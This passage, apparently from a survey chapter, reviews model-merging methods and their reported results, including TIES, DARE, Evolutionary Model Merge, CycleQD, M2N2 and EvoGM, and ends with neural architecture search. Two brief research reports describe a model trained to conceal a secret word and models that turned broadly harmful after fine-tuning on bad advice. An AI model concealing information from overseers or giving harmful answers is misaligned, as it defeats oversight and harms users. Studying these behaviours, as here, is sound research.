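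3. Average only the changes with that sign, and add the result to the base.

If both changes to the first weight survive the trimming, they add up to +0.2, so TIES uses the positive sign and discards the Japanese model's −0.2. The first weight becomes 1.4, and the merged model loses whatever the discarded change contributed to the Japanese model. Only the Japanese model changed the second weight, which becomes 1.5.

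DARE, by Le Yu and colleagues, processes task vectors before one of the other methods merges them. It deletes a random share p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, about half the changes vanish and the others double, so changes from different parents affect the same weight less often while the expected total stays the same. The random deletions introduce errors that would make the result erratic in a model with two weights but largely cancel across billions.

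| Method | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 and 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| TIES, nothing trimmed | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| DARE with p = 0.5, then task arithmetic (one possible draw) | 1.80 | 1.50 |

### Merging with fixed settings

Most demonstrations of merging use parents with clearly separate skills. Hitit and colleagues instead tested what happens when someone merges whatever fine-tuned models are publicly available. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, collected 12 fine-tuned versions of each, merged random subsets with six methods, and scored the merged models on 16 benchmarks.

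Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. With all 12 parents, it raised average accuracy about one point above the base's 55.3%, while TIES raised it by 0.1. Two newer methods, TSV-Merge, which reshapes the task vectors before combining them, and Iso-C, which reshapes their sum, lowered it by 2.4 and 5.4 points respectively. A one-point gain is small, but only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their own base, so the merged model was better than most of its parents.

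Hitit and colleagues also claim that merging usually beats the best single parent. That claim is doubtful, because in the same table 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B versions score higher than the supposed best one.

The methods are also sensitive to their settings. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) reports that TIES alone consistently failed to produce usable output in preliminary tests. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that simple averaging can outperform the more elaborate combination of DARE and TIES, depending on the models and configuration. Good settings are hard to predict from theory, but anyone can build a merged model and test it, so merge recipes are well suited to evolutionary search.

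### Evolving the mixing weights

Researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, first tried to merge Japanese and mathematics models by hand but failed to find a good recipe (Sakana AI, 2024). They then automated the search with a method they call Evolutionary Model Merge (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024). It can search over the mixing weights, the order in which layers are applied, or both in turn.

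The mixing weights were optimized with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an evolutionary algorithm for lists of numbers. CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over the search space and draws each generation from it, rather than mutating individual candidates.

1. Start with a mean, which is the current best guess, and a step size, which is how far from the mean the candidates typically fall.
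2. Draw a population of candidates, score them and rank them.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better candidates.
4. Stretch the distribution in the directions where the better candidates lay, and shrink it in the others.
5. Lengthen the step if recent moves of the mean went the same way, and shorten it if they cancelled out. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the search starts at λ = (0.5, 0.5) and draws four recipes: (0.7, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If the first two score best and count equally, the new mean is (0.65, 0.5), so the next generation will use more of the mathematics model on average. Step 4 stretches the distribution to account for settings that depend on each other. If more mathematics helps only when the Japanese share falls, the distribution becomes a tilted ellipse, and most new candidates raise one setting and lower the other.

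Akiba and colleagues merged three models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. They combined DARE with TIES and searched for the values of only six numbers, a mixing weight and a density for each parent. The density is the share of a parent's changes that the merge keeps. They also tried separate settings for groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to limited data.

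The fitness function was the share of 1,069 Japanese mathematics questions that the merged model answered correctly. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The questions were translated from the test set of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, because the mathematics models had already trained on the GSM8K training set, so their scores on it would have been misleading. Testing a thousand recipes took about 1.07 million rollouts. The model from the highest-scoring recipe was then tested on 250 other translated questions from the MGSM benchmark.

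| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, standard settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned on the 1,069 questions | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

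The search raised the score of DARE with TIES from 35.2% to 52.0%, a difference far too large to be luck on 250 questions. It also beat fine-tuning on the same data, which made WizardMath better at Japanese mathematics but worse at Japanese in general. However, the 35.2% baseline used settings from a popular tutorial, so the gain shows that tuning helps but not whether CMA-ES was needed. With only six numbers to set, a thousand random recipes might have done nearly as well. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation gives competitive results with far fewer evaluations when the search covers only mixing weights.

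The merged model's mathematical ability was not new either. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English, so its 18.4% in Japanese reflects trouble with the language, including a tendency to answer in English. Merging made an existing skill usable in Japanese, much as prompt evolution made existing skills usable by correcting the format of a model's answers, but merging stores the improvement in the weights rather than in a prompt.

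The winning recipe also had features that a person might not have chosen. The mixing weights of the three parents added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified their changes instead of averaging them. The recipe also kept an especially large share of the Japanese model's changes. Akiba and colleagues suggest that training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text had moved this model further from the base, and that DARE could not delete many of its changes without damage.

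### Evolving the order of the layers

The second kind of search changes the path through the layers without changing any weights. Text might pass through the first 20 layers of one model, jump to layer 15 of another, and later return to the first. Two models with 32 layers each provide 64 layers to choose from at each step, and a step can also be left empty, which makes 65 choices. There are therefore about 10¹⁰⁹ possible paths of 60 steps.

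Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by placing three copies of the 64-layer sequence end to end and letting the search switch each of the 192 slots on or off. This still leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁷ paths, but it excludes most of the scrambled orders that had worked badly in early tests. They started the search from a path close to one complete parent so that the first candidates would not produce nonsense.

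A layer may receive values of the wrong scale when its input comes from a layer that did not precede it in the original model. The search therefore also evolved a scaling factor for each jump between layers. Setting all these factors to 1 in the finished model lowered its performance by more than 20%.

Evolving the layer order gave weaker results than evolving the mixing weights. It raised the Japanese mathematics score from 30.0% for the better parent to 36.4%, but the new model had about 10 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and its general Japanese score fell below that of both parents. Adding the layer search to the model with evolved mixing weights raised its mathematics score from 52.0% to 55.2%, a gain of eight questions out of 250. Akiba and colleagues had tried every pairing of parents and reported the best score, so this gain is weak evidence that the layer search helped.

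In a test with larger models, the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics parent. Deleting this layer from the parent without any merging raised its score from 8.0% to 10%. The merged model reached 23.2%, so removing a harmful layer explains only a small part of the gain.

### The Japanese vision-language model

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, usually contains an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that translates between them. Akiba and colleagues kept the image parts of LLaVA 1.6 fixed and merged its language model with Shisa Gamma. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears in the same order in the model's answer. They gave a score of zero to most answers not in Japanese.

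| Model | General image questions | Japanese culture questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (parent) | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| Japanese Stable VLM | not tested | 40.5 |
| TIES, standard settings | 16.0 | 46.5 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 9.4 | 36.0 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 19.7 | 51.2 |
| Evolved layer order | 16.8 | 46.5 |
| Both searches | 20.4 | 47.6 |

In Sakana AI's example, most models call the light in a picture of a traffic light green, but the merged model calls it blue, as Japanese speakers do. The test on Japanese culture is small, with 50 questions about 42 images that the researchers selected themselves. On these questions, plain TIES did as well as the evolved layer order. On the 500 general questions, evolving the mixing weights improved on TIES by 3.7 points.

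### Lowering the cost of each evaluation

Most of the compute used to evolve a merge recipe goes to running the merged models on test questions. *MERGE³* (2025) reduces this by testing each candidate on only a few questions and estimating its score on the full set. If each candidate were tested on 2% of a 1,069-question set, or about 21 questions, a thousand candidates would need about 21,000 answers instead of over a million.

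A raw score on 21 questions would be off by about 11 points through luck alone. MERGE³ therefore uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who take different exams. In its standard form, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker with ability θ answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Once a and b are known for every question, the answers to a few questions are enough to estimate θ, and from θ the score on the rest.

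*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work (Crisostomi, 2026), reports that the method reduces the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50. The search runs on a single consumer graphics card, and on Japanese GSM8K the merged model is nearly as accurate as one found using all the data. These are the developers' own results. The method also depends on the questions behaving the same way for merged models as for the models used to calibrate the questions.

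### EvoGM and a check on CMA-ES

In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of each evaluation by learning from the recipes the search has already tested. EvoGM labels the top-scoring 30% of these recipes winners and the rest losers. It trains one small neural network to turn losing mixing weights into winning ones, and another to do the reverse. A recipe that passes through both networks should come back unchanged, which discourages the first network from turning every loser into the same winner. EvoGM then applies the first network to the current population, tests the new recipes and keeps the best. After a few steps, the best merged models replace the original parents, and the search starts again from them.

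Jiang and colleagues merged ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and tested the results on eight benchmarks. They also ran CMA-ES, the search algorithm used in Evolutionary Model Merge, on the same parents, which provides an outside check on that method. With a separate merge for each benchmark, average test accuracy was 37.3% for the best single parent, 38.4% for CMA-ES and 41.9% for EvoGM.

The advantage of searching nearly disappeared when one merged model had to handle all eight benchmarks. On the test questions, task arithmetic without a search averaged 34.7%, CMA-ES 34.9% and EvoGM 35.5%. The paper's 38.0% average for EvoGM includes scores on the validation questions, which the search had used to choose the merging recipe.

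With larger parents, based on Qwen3 8B, EvoGM averaged 60.3% and task arithmetic 51.3%. Searching therefore improved the merge greatly, but the best single parent already scored 60.0%. Jiang and colleagues also compared EvoGM with CMA-ES on 20 image classifiers, where EvoGM averaged 63.6% and CMA-ES 62.7%. EvoGM scored higher on 11 tasks, by up to 33 points, and CMA-ES on the other nine, by up to 44, so the two searches differed mostly in which tasks they did well on.

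These results are consistent with the large gain in Japanese mathematics. Akiba and colleagues merged parent models with complementary skills for a task that needed both, and used 1,069 questions for selection. Jiang and colleagues used at most 200 questions per benchmark, and their parent models' skills were less clearly complementary. They may also have tuned CMA-ES less carefully than their own competing method.

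### Darwin Family

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, use measurements of the parents to guide the search. They work at VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul. For each block of weights, they calculate an importance score for both parents. Half of it comes from simple statistics of the weights, and the other half from how differently the model's internal activity looks on reasoning questions and on everyday ones. The two importance scores give a suggested mixing ratio for the block, and the evolved recipe gives another. A further evolved number, τ, sets how much the suggestion counts:

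final ratio = τ × suggested ratio + (1 − τ) × evolved ratio

If the measurements give 80% as the share of a block's changes to take from the second parent, the recipe gives 40%, and τ is 0.5, the merge takes 60%. A recipe has 14 numbers. The search first screens out weak recipes with a proxy evaluation that builds no merged models, then builds models from the promising ones and tests them on reasoning benchmarks.

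The main model, Darwin-27B-Opus, scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Kim and colleagues say this placed it sixth among 1,252 models in April 2026. The high rank comes more from the parent models than from the search, since the parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%, and simply averaging them gave 86.1%. The search's lead of 0.8 points over averaging is equivalent to fewer than two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged the score over 30 runs, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance that these questions happen to suit one merging method.

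Their own tests also raise doubts about unguided evolution. When τ was fixed at 0, so that only the evolved ratios determined the merge, the merged model scored 84.4%, below both parents. Using only the suggested ratios gave 85.6%. If GPQA Diamond was among the benchmarks used to choose the final recipe, that selection would also account for some of the remaining lead.

### Shared ancestors, conflicting parents and overfitted recipes

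All the main results above come from parents with a common base. Jiang and colleagues limit EvoGM to such parents, and Kim and colleagues describe general merging across different bases as an open challenge, although they report one small model that combines parts of two architectures. Crisostomi's thesis includes a method that first reorders the neurons of separately trained networks so that they match, but it is for networks that learned the same task. Evolving the layer order needs no common base in principle, since it leaves the weights unchanged, but Akiba and colleagues tested it only on related models. Their scaling factors stopped working when one parent had been fine-tuned for much longer than the other.

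Merging more parents brings in more changes that can conflict. Akiba and colleagues added irrelevant models, for other languages and for biomedicine, to their three original parents and ran the search again. The score on Japanese mathematics fell from 50.0% with the original parents alone to 48.4% with four added models and 40.8% with eight. The search could have excluded the added models by setting their mixing weights to zero, but it had more numbers to tune with the same kind of feedback.

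The number of parents matters less when the method keeps the merged weights close to the base model's. In Hitit and colleagues' experiments, the average gain from task arithmetic kept rising up to 12 parents. But TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base, and their results mostly got worse as parents were added. Still, no method can supply a skill that every parent lacks.

A recipe can also overfit the questions used to select it. Jiang and colleagues had only 70 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. EvoGM raised accuracy on these from 27.1% for the base to 42.9%, but on 1,000 test questions accuracy rose only from 20.7% to 22.4%. Nearly all of the apparent gain was specific to the 70 questions, even though the search tuned only ten mixing weights. The risk increases when the winners become parents and the search continues with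 the same questions, as in EvoGM, because each round gives another chance to overfit them.

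## Merging models repeatedly over many generations

Evolutionary Model Merge tested about a thousand recipes, but every recipe combined the same original models, and the search discarded each merged model after scoring it. A population-based search keeps the best merged models and merges them again. It can therefore build a complicated combination in small steps, each of which only has to improve on models that already work. But damage can also build up, and the models in the population may become so similar that merging them adds nothing new. Sakana AI has developed two such systems, CycleQD and M2N2, which differ mainly in how they keep the population varied.

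### CycleQD

Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) wanted a single model that could write Python, operate a computer system and query databases. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately for each skill and used the three specialist models as the starting population.

CycleQD is a form of MAP-Elites that keeps one archive for each of the three skills. In each archive, one skill measures quality and the other two define the grid. In the coding archive, for example, a model's database and operating-system scores determine its cell, and models in the same cell compete on coding. Each axis has 15 ranges, so an archive has 225 cells.

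1. Move to the next archive in turn, so that each skill is the measure of quality in every third generation.
2. Draw two parents from this archive, favouring models with high scores on all three skills.
3. Merge the parents, then mutate the result.
4. Test the child on all three skills and offer it to all three archives, where it competes for a cell on that archive's skill.

For the merge, CycleQD draws two random numbers, ω₁ and ω₂, and combines the parents' task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ (their differences from the base model):

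child = base + [ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] × τ₁ + [ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] × τ₂

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the mathematics model had the task vector (0.4, 0.0) and the Japanese model (−0.2, 0.5). If ω₁ = 1.2 and ω₂ = 0.4, the shares are 75% and 25%, and the child's task vector is (0.25, 0.125). The random numbers can also be negative. If ω₁ = 1.2 and ω₂ = −0.2, the child's task vector is (0.52, −0.10), which lies beyond the mathematics model on the side away from the Japanese one.

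However often the search repeats this step, the child's task vector remains a weighted sum of the three original ones. A single merge with the right three weights could therefore produce any model that crossover alone reaches after 1,200 generations. Kuroki and colleagues added the mutation step to escape this limit. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. The mutation multiplies each strength by a separate random number, so strengths of 4 and 1 might become 6 and 0.5. Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* compares the patterns to sub-skills, such as reasoning and computation within mathematics. But the decomposition doesn't guarantee that the patterns match sub-skills, and the mutation only changes the strengths of patterns the child already has.

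At the end, CycleQD merges the best model from each archive into one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Coding | Databases | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database specialist | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system specialist | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| One model fine-tuned on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
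| Plain average of the specialists | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Mixing weights from CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Mixing weights from NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CycleQD has the highest average score, but NSGA-II, an older evolutionary algorithm that treats the three scores as separate objectives, is within a point of it. Both score about five points higher than CMA-ES, so keeping the skills separate during selection probably matters more than rotating them. The merged model also beats the operating-system specialist at its own task by 12 points, but this gain can't be attributed to evolution because simply averaging the models does equally well.

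Kuroki and colleagues then added the parts of the method one at a time. Ordinary quality-diversity search without mutation averaged 47.6%, and rotating the skills raised this to 49.4%. Adding random noise as the mutation lowered it to 48.5%, which they attribute to overfitting, while using their own mutation instead raised it to 51.7%. Favouring all-round parents added the last 0.7 points, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs.

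### How M2N2 chooses survivors and mates

Unlike other systems, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), by Abrantes and colleagues, does not require people to decide how to divide the model into parts before merging or which kinds of diversity to preserve.

Each merge uses SLERP, the interpolation along an arc described earlier, with a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. If the child takes 80% from model A and 20% from model B before the split point, it takes 20% from A and 80% from B after it. When this child becomes a parent, the next merge will usually split the weights somewhere else, which can leave three stretches with different mixtures. The mixing pattern therefore starts simple and becomes more detailed only if models with more detailed patterns survive.

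To preserve diversity, M2N2 uses the implicit form of fitness sharing, in which models that solve the same task split the credit for it:

fitness of model i = Σⱼ cⱼ × sᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

Here sᵢⱼ is model i's score on task j, and zⱼ is the sum of all the models' scores on that task. The capacity cⱼ is the total credit available for the task, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When answers are marked only right or wrong, every capacity is 1. When partial scores are possible, the capacity is the best score in the population, so a task that no model has fully solved offers less total credit.

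M2N2 draws the first parent according to fitness. It draws the second according to how well each model would complement the first:

attraction of A to B = Σⱼ [cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × max(s_Bⱼ − s_Aⱼ, 0)

Only tasks on which B beats A count, and they carry more weight if few other models solve them. Suppose A and B both solve tasks 1 and 2, and C solves only task 3. The totals zⱼ for the three tasks are then 2, 2 and 1.

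| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Fitness | A's attraction to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | – |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1 |

C solves half as many tasks as A or B but has the same fitness, because no other model solves its task. A's attraction to B is zero, since B can do nothing that A can't, so A's partner will be C. Suppose their child solves all three tasks. Its fitness is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, while A and B fall to 0.67 and C to 0.5. If the archive has room for only three models, C is removed, but the child can still solve C's task.

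### Evolving digit classifiers from random weights

Abrantes and colleagues first tested M2N2 on small networks with 19,210 weights that classify handwritten digits. The networks started with random weights, so they had no skills to combine, and the search mutated the weights by adding random noise. M2N2 reached much higher accuracy than MAP-Elites and a plain genetic algorithm, both of which used the same merging and mutation steps. Its accuracy was comparable to that of CMA-ES, which adjusted all the weights directly. Ten runs took about 15 hours with CMA-ES and about one hour with each of the other methods. The computation CMA-ES needs grows with the cube of the number of weights, so using it on all the weights of a language model would be infeasible.

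In this experiment, most of the benefit came from competition for credit, and the split point and the attraction rule made little difference. When Abrantes and colleagues weakened this competition, or used a smaller archive, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value.

They then started from two trained networks, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, and merged them without mutation. Now the split point was crucial, and attraction helped throughout. Yet the final accuracy was lower than in the earlier runs, which had started from random weights but combined merging with mutation.

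### Merging language and image models with M2N2

Abrantes and colleagues also left out mutation when they merged large models, because they considered random changes ineffective at that scale. Two other studies cast doubt on this. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using an evolutionary method that varies every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026), a study of random changes to trained models, reports that useful changes are common around the weights of large pretrained models and become more common as pretraining grows. Most of these changes improve one task and harm others, which would suit an archive that protects specialists.

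The language-model experiment combined WizardMath 7B with AgentEvol 7B, a model for agent tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Each method could test 1,000 merged models, which took about a day on four H100 processors. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
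| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one mixing weight per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

Split points added about 2.3 points. Attraction added half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, so these figures don't support the claim that it was crucial here. In a summary for Sakana AI's website, Abrantes and colleagues say the merged model excelled at both tasks, but it lost nearly half of WizardMath's mathematical performance. Sending mathematics questions to WizardMath and shopping tasks to AgentEvol would average 81.6, which is 18 points higher than the merged model. M2N2 is useful when someone needs one model instead of two.

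The image experiment combined four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, including JSDXL, which takes Japanese prompts. The search scored models only on Japanese captions. Abrantes and colleagues measured quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. M2N2 reached 13.2, CMA-ES 13.5 and the best parent 18.2, so nearly all of the gain came from merging rather than from the choice of search method.

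The merged model also handled English prompts. When Abrantes and colleagues gave it the same captions in English and Japanese, the pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for JSDXL and less than 0.6 for the others. They call this bilingual ability emergent. However, three of the parents were trained mainly on English prompts, and the merged model kept JSDXL's text encoder for Japanese, so the parents already covered both languages.

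### Merging as sexual reproduction

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, uses population genetics to predict when repeated merging should help. He starts from Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection to Darwin that if children were averages of their parents, a rare useful trait would lose half its strength at every cross and soon disappear. Genes avoid this because they are passed on whole or not at all. Weight averaging brings the problem back, because a change that only one of N parents has enters the child at 1/N of its strength.

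Sexual reproduction also has an advantage, called the Fisher–Muller effect. Two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can combine in one descendant, whereas without sex their lineages would compete until one died out. Merging should therefore help a lineage when its partner has skills it lacks and those skills survive dilution. It should make no difference when the partner has no new skills, and do harm when the two models have learned incompatible habits.

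Gilestro tested the benefit of merging by combining three specialist models, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. With a base model of 7 billion parameters, the merged model answered 87% of questions correctly, compared with 81% for the best specialist. On harder versions of the tasks, the merged model only matched the best specialist, at 41%, while sending each question to the right specialist gave 50%. Averaging the models diluted what each specialist had learned, which did little damage when the base model could nearly solve the tasks anyway, and much more when the skill depended on the specialist's training.

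To test how incompatible habits affect merging, he taught pairs of models opposite conventions for an ambiguous request, such as sorting a list in an unspecified direction. With full conflict, the merged models scored between 2% and 16% on these questions, while each parent scored 23% to 25% under its own convention. When specialists were trained on unrelated tasks, their merges improved from 76% to 95% as training increased from 1 to 12 passes over the data.

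He then compared ways of predicting the damage from a merge, using 39 pairs of models. The damage had a moderate rank correlation (0.45) with how often the parents disagreed on the same questions. It had almost no correlation (0.03) with the similarity of their weight changes once the sample included pairs that shared training data without conflicting. Kuroki and colleagues had found a strong correlation (0.83) between a measure of weight similarity and success in merging image models, but from only six pairs drawn from four specialists. Gilestro's larger and better-controlled sample is more convincing, although it covers only small adapters (sets of extra weights added to a fixed base model).

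In the most direct test of repeated merging, Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. In each generation, every lineage trained on one new skill and on some examples of its old ones. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so a lineage could gain much from merging with another early in the experiment but nothing late in it. Gilestro ran each merging policy three times.

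| Policy | Final accuracy on all six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Train one model on all six skills in turn | 0.80 |

Optional merging was ahead at first, with 0.68 against 0.60 for never merging, but the lead disappeared. Merging spread skills through the population sooner but did not improve its final performance. The curriculum made this result more likely, because training would have taught every lineage every skill even without merging. If training left some lineages without certain skills, merging might have a lasting advantage.

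The experiment didn't bear out the prediction that lineages would refuse more merges as their partners ran out of new skills. Refusals did rise under the first curriculum, where partners ran out, from 44% in the first generation to 100% in the last. But they also rose under a second curriculum, in which partners had most to offer midway through. Conflicting conventions also didn't explain when compulsory merging collapsed, since the collapse began in the fourth generation even when the conflicting skills arrived only in the fifth and sixth. The age of the adapters and the number of skills in them remain possible causes, but the experiment can't separate the two.

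CycleQD and M2N2 already guard against such a collapse, because a poor child doesn't displace a better model. In Gilestro's experiment, rejecting poor children prevented the collapse, but stopping early on a fixed schedule worked equally well. He concludes that the result comes from when merging stops, not from which merges are accepted.

### New abilities or new combinations

*Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of merging geometrically. If the mixing weights are positive and add up to 1, the merged model lies in the region between its parents, called their convex hull. Negative weights can move it outside this region, but not off the flat surface that passes through the parents. For three parents, that surface is a plane in a space with billions of dimensions.

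Their method, MERGEvolve, starts a wider search from a merged model. In each of ten rounds, it makes ten copies with random noise added to the weights, ranks them, and moves the model towards the noise in the better copies. It can therefore reach weights that no mixture of the parents would give. Without merging, however, adding noise did not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues started from the best single expert, the search ended below that expert's score on three of four benchmarks.

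To look for new abilities, they tested the evolved model on the questions that all ten experts had failed. It answered 14.0% of these correctly on ARC-Challenge, 9.5% on MMLU, 7.8% on MMLU-Pro, 6.3% on DROP and 2.3% on MATH. They conclude that the model has capabilities absent from the starting population, but they describe no control for guessing. ARC-Challenge and MMLU normally offer four options and MMLU-Pro up to ten, so random guesses would be right about 25% of the time on the first two and 10% on the third. The evolved model scored below these levels on all three. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on DROP and MATH, but a slightly altered expert might also solve a few questions that the original missed.

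However, a merged model that stays in the region between its parents can still solve problems that neither parent can, because its behaviour isn't simply an average of theirs. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) gives an example from finance. The finance model took a wrong figure from a table, and the mathematics model reasoned about unrelated companies. The merged model found both figures and calculated correctly. Its answer was new, but it combined one parent's skill in reading documents with the other's skill in arithmetic.

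Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied an ability that is harder to split between parent models. They used "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about the internal activity of another model. One parent had learned to classify this activity, and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle had trained on both tasks. The oracles then had to extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

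Zhou and Rodolà then calculated how closely any weighted sum of the parents' changes could reproduce the joint oracle's changes. The best fit accounted for 37% of them, measured by squared size. Allowing different mixing weights for each part of the network raised this only to 40%, so finer divisions, such as M2N2's split points, would probably not have helped much. The missing part was useless alone, but the more of it they added to the best fit, the more of the ability returned. Joint training had evidently produced changes that training on each task separately had not. This is the clearest case so far of an ability that recombination could not supply, although it covers only one ability in one family of adapters, and the tests did not include an evolutionary search with mutation.

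Their other experiments show which abilities survive a merge. They used models that had been trained on bad advice in a narrow field, such as medicine, and had then begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Merging two such models from different fields preserved 83% to 96% of this broader behaviour, but merging one in equal parts with a harmless model preserved only about 1%. That loss is much steeper than Jenkin's halving, so repeated merging can easily eliminate an ability that only one lineage has.

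New abilities must therefore come mainly from mutation or from training between merges. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of their own system, AC/DC. Unlike CycleQD, AC/DC also evolves the test tasks, using a large language model to write harder, easier or different ones depending on how the merged models perform. On average, at least one of eight evolved models could answer 69.0% of benchmark questions with AC/DC and 65.4% with CycleQD. Across four families of models, the evolved groups beat a single ordinary model that answered each question eight times by only about 2 points.

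Answer length is also a simpler explanation for why only the evolved models solved some of the questions. In a physics example, most competing answers ran past the 1,024-token limit, while AC/DC had selected its models under a 512-token limit, which favoured short answers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC finds skills mainly through crossover and that the starting models' capabilities limit what it can find. To get past that limit, they propose stronger mutation and fine-tuning during the search.

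## Searching for architectures within a fixed set of choices

Neural architecture search looks for the structure of an untrained network, whereas merging reuses layers that already have trained weights. An architecture sets the type, size and connections of the layers but not their weights, so a search normally has to train each new architecture before testing it.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the problem into three parts: the search space, a search method that chooses which architectures to try, and an evaluation method that estimates how good each one is. A strong result can come from any of the three, or from how people train the winning architecture afterwards.

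### How a few choices make a large space

Many of these searches look for image classifiers built from convolutions, layers that slide a small filter across an image. Suppose a network has six layers, and for each layer the search can choose a filter 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide and a narrow or wide interior. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 options per layer and 6⁶ = 46,656 architectures. Li and Talwalkar put the time needed to fully train one small image classifier at four hours on a graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, a single GPU would need about 21 years to test them all.

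With 20 layers instead of six, there would be about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ architectures. The largest space that Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) search in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* allows up to 252 settings per layer and contains about 10⁴³ architectures. To shrink the search space, researchers often search only for a cell, a small group of operations that the finished network repeats many times.

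### From NEAT to regularised evolution

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolved the structure and weights of small networks together. It began with networks that linked inputs directly to outputs, and its mutations added neurons and connections. NEAT numbered each new connection by when it first appeared, so crossover could match corresponding parts of parents with different shapes. It also grouped similar networks into species whose members shared their fitness. This gave evolution time to improve a new structure's weights before the structure had to compete with the whole population.

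Later searches mostly evolved only the architecture and trained the weights by gradient descent. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, point out that NEAT's division into generations then wastes computing time, because machines whose networks train quickly stand idle until every network in the generation has finished. Their method, regularised evolution, replaces one network at a time.

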